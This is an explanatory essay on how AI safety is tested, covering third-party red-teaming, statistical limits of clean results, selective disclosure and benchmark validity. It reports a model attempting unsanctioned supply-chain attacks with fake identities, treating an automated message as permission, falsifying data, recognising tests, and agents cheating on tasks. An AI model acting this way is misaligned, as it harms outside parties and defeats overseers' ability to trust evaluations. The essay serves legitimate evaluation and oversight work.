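A company that hires a red-team firm usually sets the scope and can choose a different firm next time, but the results can still be useful. The security firm Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 prompt-injection attacks, in work that OpenAI calls a collaboration. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, down from 27.0% for Sol. OpenAI's own test found 99.79% resistance, which would imply a chance of about 3% over 15 independent attempts (1 − 0.9979^15). The figures don't conflict, because the two tests used different attacks, but Gray Swan's test was harder for the model to withstand.

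A testing firm may find some results easier to publish than others. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra had an average success rate of 59% on a set of long hacking scenarios, compared with 27% for Sol. That is worrying for defenders, but few developers will resent an outside tester for reporting that their product is powerful.

Access is also limited by time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But 41% to 51% of Astra's samples, depending on how long it was set to reason, included a statement that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

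These case reports can show that an outsider found a particular fault, but not how often outsiders find faults that a company's own staff would have missed, because nobody publishes a list of the tests that companies refused or that ended without a published result. They also can't establish whether a finding changed a release. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra within days of the institute's full report on GPT-6 Astra, partly because that model did not stay within its permitted scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the cancellation to the same kind of danger. The institute's work may have influenced the decision, or OpenAI's own tests may have been enough.

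### Two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and described it as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September, the UK institute reported that Astra was more likely than Sol to attack outsiders without permission. Both organisations tested the models on very hard hacking exercises with the product's usual safeguards switched off, so neither result is an estimate of how often customers will see such behaviour.

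OpenAI built its test after its models took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. It planted a second flag in the surrounding test system, which the model had no permission to attack. Stealing this flag took enough effort that a model was unlikely to do it by accident. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Sol went after the planted flag in 48.2% of cases. The system card published that day puts the rate at 55.4%, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days earlier, puts it at 56%. OpenAI doesn't reconcile these figures, though it warns in the card that scores for older models can vary between versions. All three sources put Astra's rate at zero. Astra solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time, so in nearly every run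 it failed and still left the planted flag alone.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's test. The team placed each model in the middle of a long hacking exercise and gave it a summary of earlier failed attempts, a list of the networks it could attack, and an internet connection that somebody seemed to have left on by mistake. Another AI model simulated the computers, websites and people, so no attack could reach anyone real. The team ran each of the 100 scenarios five times.

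The worst outcome was a supply-chain attack, in which the model adds malicious code to a public software project, and the code reaches everyone who installs it, including the target. Astra tried to deliver such code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios. During these attempts, Astra created fake identities, made harmless contributions before malicious ones, and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

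Both results can be true because the two tests offer different ways to break the rules. In OpenAI's test, the forbidden prize is part of the testing equipment, and taking it amounts to cheating. In the institute's test, the forbidden route involves strangers on the internet. OpenAI did not train Astra on this trap, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and that training may have carried over better to one setting than the other.

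Differences in skill may also explain part of the gap. Runs in the institute's test often ended with a model stuck on a simulated CAPTCHA or unable to get a disposable email address. Astra is better at hacking, so it may have completed attacks that Sol would have been just as willing to make. A completed attack does the same harm either way, but the difference between skill and willingness matters for OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned.

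The institute chose 10 of its 100 scenarios because Astra had misbehaved most often in them during early testing, which could inflate the overall rate. In those ten, Astra attempted the worst kind of attack in 26 of 50 runs. If the 29% figure covers all 100 scenarios, leaving these out lowers it only to about 27%.

The wording of the instructions mattered much more. When Souly and colleagues added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, attacks in those ten scenarios fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. OpenAI could fairly reply that most of the behaviour came from reading vague instructions loosely, but four attacks after an explicit prohibition are still hard to excuse. Astra also asked for permission in 82% of runs in these scenarios, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs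 it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that no human had written the message.

The most serious doubt is whether Astra attacked because it had recognised the simulation. It pointed out real flaws in the simulated environment, apparently more often than the older models did, and sometimes gave them as its reason for attacking. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the increase. But Astra also reported flaws that did not exist, once miscounting a 64-character file fingerprint as 63 characters, and it attacked targets that it had earlier called probably real.

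OpenAI's card includes the institute's results from an earlier version of the test, in which Astra made such attacks in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The institute then made the simulation more realistic, and the rate rose to 29%. If Astra attacked only when it recognized the simulation, the rate should have fallen. The institute also changed other things, including how many turns the simulating model had, so this is only modest evidence against that explanation. In OpenAI's test, suspicion could have made Astra behave better, because a model that suspects a trap has a reason to leave the bait alone.

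OpenAI's narrow result still holds, but its general claim does not. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI told the public that Astra was stronger at "staying within its authorized scope", without mentioning the institute's tests. The full card reports those tests but gives no figures for Sol, so a reader on release day could not tell how the two models compared. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* repeated the 48.2% and 0% figures, attributing them to OpenAI. The comparison that favored Sol appeared 25 days later, when customers were already using Astra.

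### Gray Swan's public tracker

The Astra dispute involved one company's models and two tests whose results readers could not compare. In early December 2026, Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents from different companies cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. The rate was 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest rate at 62.8%, so customers can learn little about how often a model cheats from its maker alone.

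Differences this large are unlikely to be noise. The small ones deserve more caution, because 25 scenarios cover few of the situations an agent will meet, however often Gray Swan repeats them. If it ran every scenario equally often, a rate of 0.8% could mean that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The average would then greatly understate the risk for a customer whose work resembles that scenario.

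Evaluators also have to detect cheating when they score a test. When AISI examined this behaviour, every model it tested tried to cheat, and asking the models about it did not reliably reveal it.

Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the results because it develops red-teaming tools, and a ranking that shows many agents misbehaving is good advertising for them. It has also worked with OpenAI, whose model ranked first. Neither fact is evidence that the firm skewed the results. Outsiders could check them more easily if they had all the scenarios and transcripts, but publishing everything would let developers train their models on the test.

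### The public as testers

Members of the public have a different sort of independence, since most don't work for an AI company or hope to sell anything to one. Large numbers took part in the 2023 DEF CON exercise, although each person had only 50 minutes to test.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, published in October 2025, describes three later pilots that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran with public bodies in 2024. The first supplied red teamers for the NIST pilot that tested the meal planner, the journey planner and the television chatbot. Any adult living in the United States could join online, and 457 people enrolled.

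The 30 highest scorers went on to a security conference in October 2024, where they split into two teams and attacked office software from four suppliers. They looked for six categories of risk drawn from NIST's guidance on generative AI. The organisers also asked them whether those categories were useful for red teaming.

The third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested for cultural bias in nine countries and nine languages. It produced data for new benchmarks, which the Singapore government is pursuing. This exercise is probably the paper's best argument for public testing, because a team of English-speaking specialists could not have done the work. However, the paper gives no failure rates for any of the three exercises and does not compare the results with what professionals would have found in the same time. It shows that governments can organise such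 events, but not that the events uncover more than ordinary red teaming.

People also disagree about the public's role in testing. Some see it as a source of labour, since companies need many attackers with varied backgrounds and can recruit volunteers cheaply. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI Red-Teaming Is a Sociotechnical System. Now What?*, urge researchers to study who does this work, on what terms, and what psychological harm it may cause. They compare it to content moderation, which also involves steady exposure to disturbing material.

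On the other view, the public should have a say in what counts as harm and in what companies build. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take this position in *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. They want the public to do more than attack systems that companies have already built. By then a company has usually decided what the product is for, and volunteers can only help reduce its harms.

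*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* argues both that public exercises help civil society keep its power to set the agenda and that they provide red teamers for small firms that could not otherwise afford them. In the first two pilots, volunteers mostly supplied labour, judging by who chose the targets and the harms. Those at the conference could criticise the six risk categories, but nothing in the paper suggests that they could have added another or kept a product off the market.

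Critics of public testing often object that lay people lack the skills to test for the most serious threats, and they are largely right. Few volunteers could judge whether a recipe for a nerve agent would work, and no responsible company would give them a model without safeguards to find out. The institute's simulated network took GPT-6.2 Astra more than 15 hours of protocol analysis and cryptography, which is too long a task for a visitor to attempt at a conference. Open competition can find some talented people, as the selection of 30 from 457 suggests, but testing for dangerous capabilities will still require specialists with secure access.

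The objection has less force against giving the public a say. Skill determines who should carry out an attack, but people can recognise many harms without a laboratory. A Tamil speaker who has never written code can tell a company that its chatbot insults her community, and can reasonably ask why nobody tested it in Tamil before launch.

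## What a clean test result can prove

The best possible result of any test, whoever runs it, is that nothing went wrong. Suppose the pharmacy repairs its chatbot and asks it 500 new questions, and this time the pharmacist finds no harmful answers. The harm rate may still be well above zero. A chatbot that gives one harmful answer in every 1,000 would answer all 500 questions harmlessly about 61% of the time. Medical statisticians worked out decades ago how much one can conclude from such a result, and the same arithmetic applies to chatbots.

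### The rule of three

In 1983 the statistician James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand asked what a doctor can conclude when none of her patients has had a particular complication. Their answer is known as the rule of three. If none of *n* patients had the complication, the doctor can be 95% confident that the risk is at most 3/*n*.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain where the 3 comes from in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If each patient independently has a risk *p* of an adverse event, the probability that none of *n* patients has one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The rule gives the highest risk at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The exact solution is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* for *n* above about 30 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

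AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model responds harmlessly to all of them, the exact one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

Eypasch and colleagues, who were surgeons, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from damage to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the true risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call an operation the method of choice based on a single series.

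The bound is a worst case, and the most likely rate is lower. A small series has a higher bound because it contains less information, even if its patients were in no more danger. "95% confident" means that a model with a rate above the bound would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that this model's rate is below the bound. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, put the rule more plainly: after no events among *n* patients, three among the next *n* would be quite possible.

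Worst cases also make poor inputs for further calculations. Suppose the pharmacy is choosing between a chatbot with 200 clean answers and one with 2,000. The bounds are 1.5% and 0.15%, so the first looks ten times as dangerous, although neither has given a harmful answer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that such caution may backfire, and recommends using everything already known about the risk as well as the new data. That requires a way to combine a test result with earlier beliefs.

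### How far a clean result should move belief

An unsafe model with a harm rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of passing a test of *n* independent prompts. With 520 prompts, the chance of a clean result is 0.5% at a harm rate of 1%, 59.4% at 0.1%, and 94.9% at 0.01%.

An acceptable model would usually pass a safety test, but an unsafe one might too, so the strength of a clean result as evidence depends on how much more often the acceptable model would pass. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) measures this with a likelihood ratio, the probability that an unsafe model passes divided by the probability that an acceptable one does. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a software-security company, says the mathematics is elementary and dates from 1983. Her contribution is to work out what it implies for AI testing.

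In her main example, an unsafe model has a harm rate of 0.1% and an acceptable one has a rate of 0.05%. She uses half because, by her account, a 50% reduction is the most common improvement claimed in safety reports. The unsafe model passes all 520 prompts 59.4% of the time and the acceptable one 77.1% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.594/0.771, or 0.77. Someone who began with even odds that the model is unsafe multiplies them by this ratio to get odds of 0.77 to 1, so the clean result lowers their estimate of the chance that it is unsafe from 50% to 43.5%.

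A clean result is strong evidence of safety only when an unsafe model would probably have failed the test, so the same 520 prompts are much more informative about a common harm than a rare one. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and a safe model on 0.5%, the likelihood ratio is 0.07, and a clean result lowers even odds to about a 7% chance that the model is unsafe. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, the ratio is 0.97 and the chance is still above 49%.

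Kaur turns the formula round to find how many clean prompts a tester needs. If the ratio has to be at or below some threshold τ, and the acceptable rate is a fraction *r* of the unsafe rate *p*, then *n* must be at least about −ln τ / (*p*(1 − *r*)). Her figures for *r* = 0.5 are these:

| Harm rate of an unsafe model | Under 5% chance that it passes | Odds of "unsafe" halved | Odds cut to a tenth | Odds cut to a hundredth |
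|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Each time the harm becomes ten times rarer, the tester needs about ten times as many prompts. Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials, and calculates that below about 1.4 harms per 100,000, even a test of that size cannot halve the odds. The 100,000 figure is a guess about budgets, and a large company could probably exceed it, since OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra. But running a million trials would only lower the threshold tenfold, to about 1.4 harms per million.

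Her choice of rates also matters. An acceptable model with half the harm rate of an unsafe one is hard to tell apart from it. If the acceptable model never failed and the unsafe one had a harm rate of 0.1%, 520 clean prompts would lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 37%. That is better than 43.5% but still far from reassuring.

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be and how likely the model seemed to be unsafe before the test. Kaur sets the threshold at 1/(*L* × *O*), where *L* is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release needlessly, and *O* is the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. A regulator who puts *L* at 100 and starts from even odds needs a ratio of 0.01, which is the last column of the table. A regulator with the same *L* who starts from a one-in-ten chance that the model is unsafe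 needs a ratio of 0.09. At a harm rate of 0.1%, that takes about 4,800 clean prompts instead of 9,204. So two people can read a clean result correctly and still disagree about the release. For example, a company that already trusts its model will be satisfied sooner than a wary customer.

When harms are rare, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, as many critics of benchmarks would expect. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.05%, one harmful answer in 520 has a likelihood ratio of 1.54 and moves even odds to about 61% unsafe, a larger shift than a clean result produces in the other direction. Kaur finds that the clean result becomes the stronger evidence once the unsafe rate is above about 0.13%, and that at 1% it carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. At 1%, both results favour the acceptable model. An unsafe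 model would average about five harmful answers in 520 prompts and an acceptable one between two and three, so seeing only one suggests the lower rate.

These ratios concern how often a model causes harm. But no number of clean answers could prove that a model *cannot* do something, and one reproducible failure, like the nurse's, practically refutes that claim.

Kaur also checked eight public test suites, which have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to give a model with a 1% harm rate less than a 5% chance of passing. None has the 2,995 needed to do the same for a model with a 0.1% harm rate. The suites are worse for comparing two models. A tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% four times out of five. With AdvBench, a tester would detect it 22.6% of the time, and with the largest suite, 59.3%.

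These percentages are rough because companies have published few measured harm rates, so Kaur had to assume them. She also admits that the suites measure different things. XSTest uses harmless questions to test whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz, so a perfect score on either would put no bound on a harm rate. The main conclusion is more robust because it depends mostly on the number of prompts. Public benchmarks of this size can support claims about harms that occur once in 100 answers, but they provide very little evidence about harms that occur once in 10,000.

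### When a red team finds nothing

These limits also apply to red teams, even though they don't draw their prompts at random. Kaur extends the formula to cover them. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a red-team campaign produces harm from an unsafe model, and *q*₀ the probability that it produces harm from an acceptable one. If none of *n* independent campaigns produces harm, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]^*n*.

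A skilled red team's failure to break a model can be strong evidence that the model is acceptable. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then 0.11 times as likely with an unsafe model as with an acceptable one (0.1/0.9), which lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. A benchmark would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence against a harm rate of 0.1%.

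Suppose instead that the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. A failure then has a ratio of only 0.67, and even five failed campaigns in a row provide less evidence than one failure by the better procedure. If the campaign succeeds equally often against both, its failure provides no evidence. Kaur chose these percentages to illustrate the formula, and they don't describe any real red team, but they show why a high attack success rate doesn't make a procedure a good test of safety. Such rates are also difficult to compare between companies.

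The formula is easy to misuse by miscounting trials. An expert who tries 100 prompts and bases each on the answer to the last has run one trial, because all her attempts depend on the same person, the same ideas and the same early luck. A second trial means starting again with a different attacker (or, for software, a different random seed), without using anything found in the first. The nurse's 40 attempts on the pharmacy's chatbot could therefore be a single trial if each built on the one before.

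Anthropic's claim that more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 is hard to interpret for the same reason, since we can't work out the number of independent trials from the number of hours. Suppose a campaign would find a universal jailbreak 30% of the time in a system that had one. If we started at even odds that a jailbreak exists, one failed campaign would lower the probability only to about 41%, while ten independent failures would lower it to about 3%. The reported hours could represent one campaign, ten independent ones, or anything in between.

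To find the real figure, which may not be 30%, a company needs a positive control. It gives the red team a model known to have the fault and counts how often the team finds it. Kaur writes that companies routinely build such reference models but almost never report the success rate against them. The other probability, *q*₀, is harder to estimate because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable. And if the model under test recognises the test and behaves better, results from the reference model will overstate how well the procedure distinguishes faulty models from acceptable ones. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) proposes using ideas from the economics of monitoring and testing to deal with such models.

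### What counts as a separate trial

Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and ten rewordings of a question about paracetamol don't give the pharmacy ten independent results. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts contain about as much information as 153 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a bound of about 2% instead of 0.6%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the groups for any formal bound.

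A company can also leave unclear what it is counting. Anthropic's 2023 card for Claude 2 reports a test with 328 prompts, four of which led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and did not state how many of those were harmful, which is the number that matters to customers because they receive responses.

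In a preliminary review of nine company documents, Kaur found only one test of a harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the documents had the information needed to correct for similar prompts. The newest dates from May 2025, so the review cannot show whether documents from 2026 are better.

Testing only one response to each prompt can be especially misleading, because language models choose their words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests led to a harmful answer. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

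For many of the requests, the chance of a harmful answer was tiny but above zero, so these figures don't mean that Llama gave harmful answers 74% of the time. Still, a determined user can generate another answer to the same request. Even without such users, a harm that occurs once in a million answers will happen on average once a day in a service that gives a million answers a day.

### Measuring harms too rare to wait for

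Angell and colleagues avoid having to sample 10,000 answers to every question by using importance sampling, an old method for estimating the probability of rare events. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and weight each answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version produces a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the real model does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. The method can estimate harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 answers sampled from the real model would usually include no harmful ones.

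This matters for Kaur's limit, which assumes that every trial is an ordinary draw from the model. She writes that the limit would change if someone showed that adaptive methods could find rare harms with fewer trials than her formula requires. Importance sampling does something close to this, but only for one question at a time, and only for testers who can inspect and alter the model's internals, which an outside tester with a chat window can't do. Angell and colleagues also found that an innocent rewording can change the chance of harm by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one question is therefore a poor guide to the next, although they had some success predicting the risk on new questions by combining many estimates.

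*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, without access to the model's internals. Suppose one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long answer, and one in ten of those produces an answer that practically never ends. The probability of a practically endless answer is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The tester only has to estimate a probability of 1 in 10 at each stage, because she searches among prompts similar to those that passed the previous stage. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, and it worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

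Eshra and colleagues measured runaway length and repetition, faults that waste money but don't injure anyone. Their prompts are also artificial, assembled by software from word fragments, and a better statistical method only improves the answer for the prompts it is given. They state that their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often anything happens in real use.

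### From test prompts to customers' questions

Every bound in this section applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose all 500 of the pharmacy's questions use the official names of medicines, and the chatbot fails only when a customer uses a shop-brand name. The chatbot would pass the test every time, and the 0.6% bound would be correct for questions that use official names. But the bound would put no limit on the harm rate among customers who use shop-brand names, even if most customers use them.

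To measure how far two popular benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from ordinary use, Kaur compared their prompts with 9,089 real questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions.

The benchmark prompts differ from ordinary use partly by design, because they imitate people who want something harmful, and most customers don't. Kaur accepts that the prompts may still be close to real attacks, but she knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Her comparison therefore supports the fairly limited conclusion that a clean result on these benchmarks can't be used to bound harm in everyday conversations. Such a bound requires either sampling everyday conversations or showing that their difference from the benchmark prompts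 doesn't matter. The harm rates that companies observe after release are a separate kind of evidence.

### Publishing only the passes

These calculations also assume that readers learn the result of every test. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that companies have reasons to present their systems in a good light and may disclose selectively. Selective disclosure can make a clean result much weaker evidence, even if everything published is true.

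Suppose an acceptable model passes a test 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 40% of the time. A customer who starts with even odds and sees a pass should conclude that the model is acceptable with probability 0.95/(0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%. Now suppose the company runs three independent versions of the test and publishes only a passing result. An acceptable model will almost certainly pass at least once (1 − 0.05³ = 99.99%), and an unsafe one will do so 78.4% of the time (1 − 0.6³). Given this selection, a customer who sees the published pass should conclude that the model is acceptable with probability only 0.9999/(0.9999 + 0.784), or about 56%.

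A customer who doesn't know about the other two tests will still put the probability that the model is acceptable at 70%. If she could see all three results, three passes would raise that probability to about 93%, while one pass and two failures would lower it to under 2%. She can't tell these cases apart when the company publishes only a single pass. Real versions of a test would share some questions or graders, so they would be less independent than these and the distortion would be smaller.

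Economists have studied a very similar problem since the early 1980s. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one furnace is the cheapest to own. The customer should wonder what the other charts look like.

In theory, a customer can treat a company's silence as evidence of a bad result. Suppose ten companies have all tested their models and can prove their results at no cost. If none of them publishes, customers assume that every model is average, so the company with the best result gains by publishing. Customers then think less of the other nine, which gives the second-best company a reason to publish too. This continues until only the company with the worst result is silent, and customers can infer that its result is the worst. Economists call this process unravelling. In the example of the three tests, a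 company whose model failed all three would publish nothing. About 21.6% of unsafe models fail all three, compared with about 1 in 8,000 acceptable ones, so a customer who knew that the tests had taken place could be almost certain that a silent company's model was unsafe.

In practice she usually doesn't know whether the company ran a test that its card leaves out. The company may also have a respectable reason for withholding a result. A detailed account of a weapons test might help someone build the weapon, and Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence because of the risk of helping other developers go faster. Economists treat such reasons as costs of disclosure. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) analyses the case where only the company knows how large the cost is, and finds conditions under which unravelling breaks down. An outsider who can't tell whether a company withheld a result for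 such a reason or because it was embarrassing cannot treat every silence as an admission.

People are also slower to suspect the worst than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a simple game in which one player could reveal or withhold a fact that mattered to the other. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of their partners were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A column on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

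A system card presents a different problem, because it may contain hundreds of pages of true results chosen from a larger number. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation on 414 students. A "sender" knew whether an urn was red or yellow and saw some balls drawn from it, each marked with a letter from A to D. A ball had a 45% chance of being an A if the urn was red and a 10% chance if it was yellow. The sender chose which balls to show to a "receiver", who then estimated the chance that the urn was red. Senders earned more when that estimate was higher, whatever the urn's colour.

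When the sender had only one ball and it was an A, the correct estimate was 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82%, and receivers gave 82% on average. When the sender had 50 balls and could show one, an A meant very little, because even the yellow urn would almost always supply one. The correct estimate would have been about 50% if every sender had picked the best ball, but it was somewhat higher because a minority refused to show flattering balls from a yellow urn. Receivers knew that the sender had 50 balls to choose from, but they didn't allow for it enough and gave 64%. Readers of a system card are worse placed than these students, because they don't know how many results the company had to choose from.

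Farina and colleagues conclude that requiring a company to publish a certain number of results prevents it from hiding everything, but that a company with many results to choose from would publish that many anyway and pick the best ones. In the experiment, senders with 10 or 50 balls filled at least 95% of their slots even when no rule required it. California's requirement to publish summaries of risk assessments could have the same weakness, depending on how much a summary may leave out. The obvious remedy is to make companies register their tests in advance, as is done in medicine.

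Registration could backfire, however. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, models a company and a regulator who both want to withdraw a product if it is definitely unsafe, but the regulator is alarmed by weaker evidence. If every test is public, the company may stop testing while the evidence still looks good, because another test might alarm the regulator but not the company. If tests are private, the company can keep testing, and it will withdraw the product itself if the results are bad enough. Herresthal finds that private testing leaves both better off when the regulator initially favours the product and their standards are far apart. When their standards are close, the company would have tested just as much in public, so secrecy only lets it hide results the regulator should have seen.

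The argument depends on the company deciding how much to test. A rule that required companies to register their tests and do a minimum amount of testing would prevent them from stopping early.

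## Whether test scores measure safety

Counting clean answers helps only if the scoring rule identifies harmful ones. If the pharmacist passes every answer that ends with "ask your doctor", the chatbot could recommend 500 overdoses and still get a perfect score. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1950s, because they can't observe traits like intelligence or anxiety directly and must infer them from answers to questions. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is named for. Nobody can observe a model's safety directly either, so the same question applies to every safety test.

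### How carefully researchers build benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for the word "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", and found 2,189 matches. A language model discarded those that were plainly off topic, and 29 experts checked the remaining 522 by hand.

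For each paper included, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, what task it used to do so, how the authors scored the answers, and what they claimed based on the scores. GSM8K, for example, uses school maths problems to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning and gives credit only for answers that exactly match the correct one.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions concerned concepts that experts dispute, such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted definition. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

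Many benchmark authors also used whatever questions were available, which can distort scores in ways that are easy to miss. For instance, a maths exam that bans calculators uses numbers small enough to work with by hand, so a model's score on it won't predict how well the model handles large ones. Exams also rarely ask the same question in several wordings, although a small change in wording can change a model's answer.

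The review is better evidence about how carefully researchers work than about how many benchmarks are valid. A paper that never defends its benchmark may still contain a good one, and some of the defences that counted towards the 53.4% were thin. Two reviewers coded the same paper in 46 cases, and their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, which may be better or worse. Still, academic benchmarks matter outside universities. Bean and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks".

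### Leaked questions and selected entries

Even a well-designed benchmark loses validity once web pages that quote its questions end up in models' training data. Bean and colleagues think this has probably helped to raise scores on GSM8K. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI measured the effect by testing models on more than 1,000 new problems of the same kind. Some models' accuracy fell by as much as 8%, while the leading models of the time did about as well as before. Uneven inflation like this can change models' ranking as well as their scores, which is a problem for anyone choosing between them.

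Leaked test material can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is, depending on what the test measures. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that came to light more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so leaked answers can't explain its whole lead. If they did, the original score would exaggerate the danger. But when a list of harmful requests leaks, a developer can train a model to refuse exactly those requests, and the model will look safer than it is.

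Companies can also inflate a score by choosing which version of a model to enter. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site had let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the result they liked, and that Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

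Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance moves each one's score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points above that version's true level. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the top scorer's lead will be genuine, but readers can't tell how much from the published score.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* draws on about 100 critical studies and lists gaming and misaligned incentives among the systemic flaws of benchmarking. A company that tops a leaderboard gains customers and investors, and researchers gain citations when companies adopt their benchmark, but hardly anyone gains from proving that a popular benchmark is flawed.

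### Safety scores that follow capability

A benchmark can be free of leaks and still measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues investigated whether safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary capability benchmarks don't.

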